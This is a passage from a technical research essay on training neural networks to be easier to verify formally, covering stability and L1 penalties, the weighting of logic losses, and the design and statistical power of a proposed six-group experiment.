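Scale also affects how hard a threshold property is to prove. Suppose the correct class's true lowest score is 1.0, but the relaxation guarantees only 0.4. The property holds at a threshold of 0.7, but the verifier has to split to prove it. Doubling the last layer raises the guaranteed score to 0.8, so the proof needs no split. Doubling does not help prove a ranking. A penalty on the last layer therefore makes a threshold property both less likely to hold and harder to prove. Leaving the last layer out of the penalty avoids the direct effect. Stability penalties already leave it out because they cover only hidden neurons.

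The condition that Yang and colleagues use compares V at one step with V at the next and with ρ, so multiplying V and ρ by the same positive number doesn't affect whether the condition holds. Shrinking the controller's weights is riskier, since a weaker controller may fail to bring the system back.

### Small balls and large boxes

Whether a neuron is stable depends on the input region. A neuron with input x − 0.5, where x ranges from 0 to 1, is unstable over the full range. Over a ball of radius 0.1, it is unstable only if the centre lies within 0.1 of 0.5, which holds for a fifth of possible centres. In Liu and colleagues' smallest MNIST network trained with TRADES, 72.0% of neurons were stable at ε = 0.1, 34.8% at ε = 0.2 and 6.2% at ε = 0.3.

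Properties of controllers often cover far larger regions. Flinkow and colleagues (2025) give one for ACAS Xu. It requires that the network never rank "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, and one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The property doesn't restrict the two angles, so the region includes an aircraft in any direction and on any heading.

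A stability penalty is much more restrictive over a single large box than over the separate balls used with image classifiers. Each training image has its own ball, and the network can use different on/off patterns in different balls. If every neuron is stable over one large box, the pattern is the same throughout and the network is linear over the whole box. A score that is high for an aircraft straight ahead and lower on both sides cannot be linear in the angle. The penalty then conflicts directly with the task, and I expect either a larger loss of accuracy or a penalty that stabilises few neurons.

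The verifier in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* already exploits neurons that are stable on only part of a region. A penalty could also work on parts of the box if training drew small sub-boxes at random and computed the bounds on those. This would suit a verifier that splits the input region, as α,β-CROWN did for Yang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues do something similar when they cluster the points near the edge and compare patterns only within each cluster.

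For large boxes, the distance penalty of Tsay is a better candidate than the RS loss, whose gradient vanishes when bounds are wide.

### Balancing three terms

Even two loss terms are hard to balance. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, tried 15 values of λ between 0 and 10 for each combination of logic and data. The best values ranged from 0.4 to 10, results did not rise or fall steadily with λ, and short training runs did not reliably predict the results of long ones. They also found that a badly chosen λ could make a weak logic look better than a strong one. Searching 15 values of μ as well would take 225 runs per combination.

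The 2026 experiments avoid the search by setting λ from the sizes of the gradients:

$$\lambda = \alpha\,\frac{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{pred}}\rVert}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{logic}}\rVert}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

If the prediction gradient has length 2 and the logic gradient has length 8, λ is 0.125 and the weighted logic gradient has length 1. It is always half as long as the prediction gradient, whichever logic is in use. (If the logic gradient is exactly zero, the formula divides by zero and the software needs a separate rule.)

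A penalty with a fixed μ upsets this balance over time. Suppose that early in training the gradients have lengths 2 for prediction, 1 for logic and 0.3 for the penalty after weighting by μ. Later the prediction gradient may shrink to 0.2, which reduces the logic gradient to 0.1. An L1 gradient does not shrink as the network's weights do, so the penalty gradient could still be 0.3, now the largest of the three.

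Setting μ by the same formula keeps the lengths at 2, 1 and 1, but if the logic and penalty gradients point in opposite directions, they cancel and neither has any effect. The penalty would also never fade, since the formula would magnify its gradient even when only a few neurons were still unstable.

*SMiLE* (2025) describes another approach, in a network architecture designed for simple verification. It trains with dual ascent, which raises the weight on property violations step by step for as long as any remain. If a fixed stability or sparsity penalty were added, the logic loss would eventually outweigh it wherever the two conflicted. But networks would be harder to compare, because the logic loss would have a different weight in each one.

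Adding a penalty changes the effective weight of the logic loss, whatever the method. Anyone comparing networks trained with and without the penalty should record λ throughout training. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of a weaker logic loss for an effect of the penalty itself.

### What the existing controls leave out

The difference between Flinkow and colleagues' logic-trained networks and their baseline combines the effect of the logic loss with the effect of the attacks used in training. Researchers disagree about how much adversarial training alone helps a verifier. Xiao and colleagues write that it makes networks easier to verify, though not easy enough, while Liu and colleagues write that it does not improve verifiability.

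Comparing QLL with DL2 avoids most of this problem, but QLL's lead still comes from both a better attack and a better loss at the point the attack finds.

### A crossed experiment

An experiment with six groups of networks could separate these causes:

| Loss at the attacked point | No penalty | L1 penalty | Stability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | A | B | C |
| Logic loss | D | E | F |

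All six groups would also train on the ordinary prediction loss at clean inputs. The same attack, with the same number of steps, would choose the bad point in every group. QLL's loss is a sensible choice for the attack, since its gradient does not vanish. The top-row groups would then apply the prediction loss at that point, and the bottom-row groups would apply the logic loss.

Group D minus group A gives the effect of the logic loss with attacks held equal. Group C minus group A gives the effect of the stability penalty alone. The interaction is (F − D) − (C − A), which is negative if the penalty helps less when a logic loss is present. Running the bottom row with both DL2 and QLL would test the prediction about vanishing gradients and bring the total to nine groups.

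The property should allow both effects to show. Robustness on MNIST with QLL is a good candidate, at 46.0% verified and 30.0% undecided. The clothing property with DL2 is another, at 36.6% undecided. A threshold property would be a useful contrast, because L1 should harm it most.

For every check, the experimenters would record:

- **Outcome and time.** Running each check for up to 600 seconds and logging when it ends also gives the results at 30 and 120 seconds. A lead that shrinks as the limit grows came at least partly from faster proofs.
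- **Unstable neurons.** The count should use the same bounding method for every group, and preferably a verifier's bounds, because a penalty on interval bounds would look too good if judged by interval bounds.
- **Margins.** The lowest margin that an attack finds is never below the true one, and the relaxation's bound before any split is never above it. Together they enclose the true margin, and a wide gap usually means loose bounds.
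- **Accuracy.** Each penalty needs several strengths, so that the groups can be compared at similar clean accuracy.

Using a second verifier would guard against results that depend on one tool. Marabou and α,β-CROWN make a good pair because they work very differently. For example, scattered zeros in the weights may help Marabou but do little for α,β-CROWN, which runs on GPUs. With both tools, only cases that neither can decide widen the range for the true satisfaction rate, and any contradiction between them reveals an error.

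### How many training runs it would take

QLL's verified rate for MNIST robustness had a standard deviation of 23.2 points over five runs. The five-run average therefore has a standard error of 23.2/√5, or about 10 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 15. A comparison with five runs per group could miss a real difference of 20 points.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

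$$n = 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs, where σ is the standard deviation. The smaller deviation below is that of QLL's clothing networks with a hardness of 5.

| Difference to detect | Runs per group, σ = 23.2 | Runs per group, σ = 12.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 10 | 3 |
| 20 points | 22 | 6 |
| 10 points | 85 | 24 |

The formula underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small. Detecting an interaction takes twice as many runs per group as detecting a difference of the same size between two groups, because it involves four averages instead of two. Giving matching runs the same initial weights and image order might reduce the number needed, but only if their results are then positively correlated.

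Averages can also hide differences between training runs, as they did for DL2 on MNIST robustness. A penalty might change how often training succeeds without changing how good the successful runs are. Publishing the result of every run would show this.

Six groups of 22 runs would produce 132 networks, and testing each on 100 images would require 13,200 checks. If 30% of them ran to a limit of 600 seconds, those checks alone would take about 27 days one after another. Flinkow and colleagues spent almost nine days of computing time on verification, so this experiment is larger than theirs, but a university group that can run checks in parallel could still do it.
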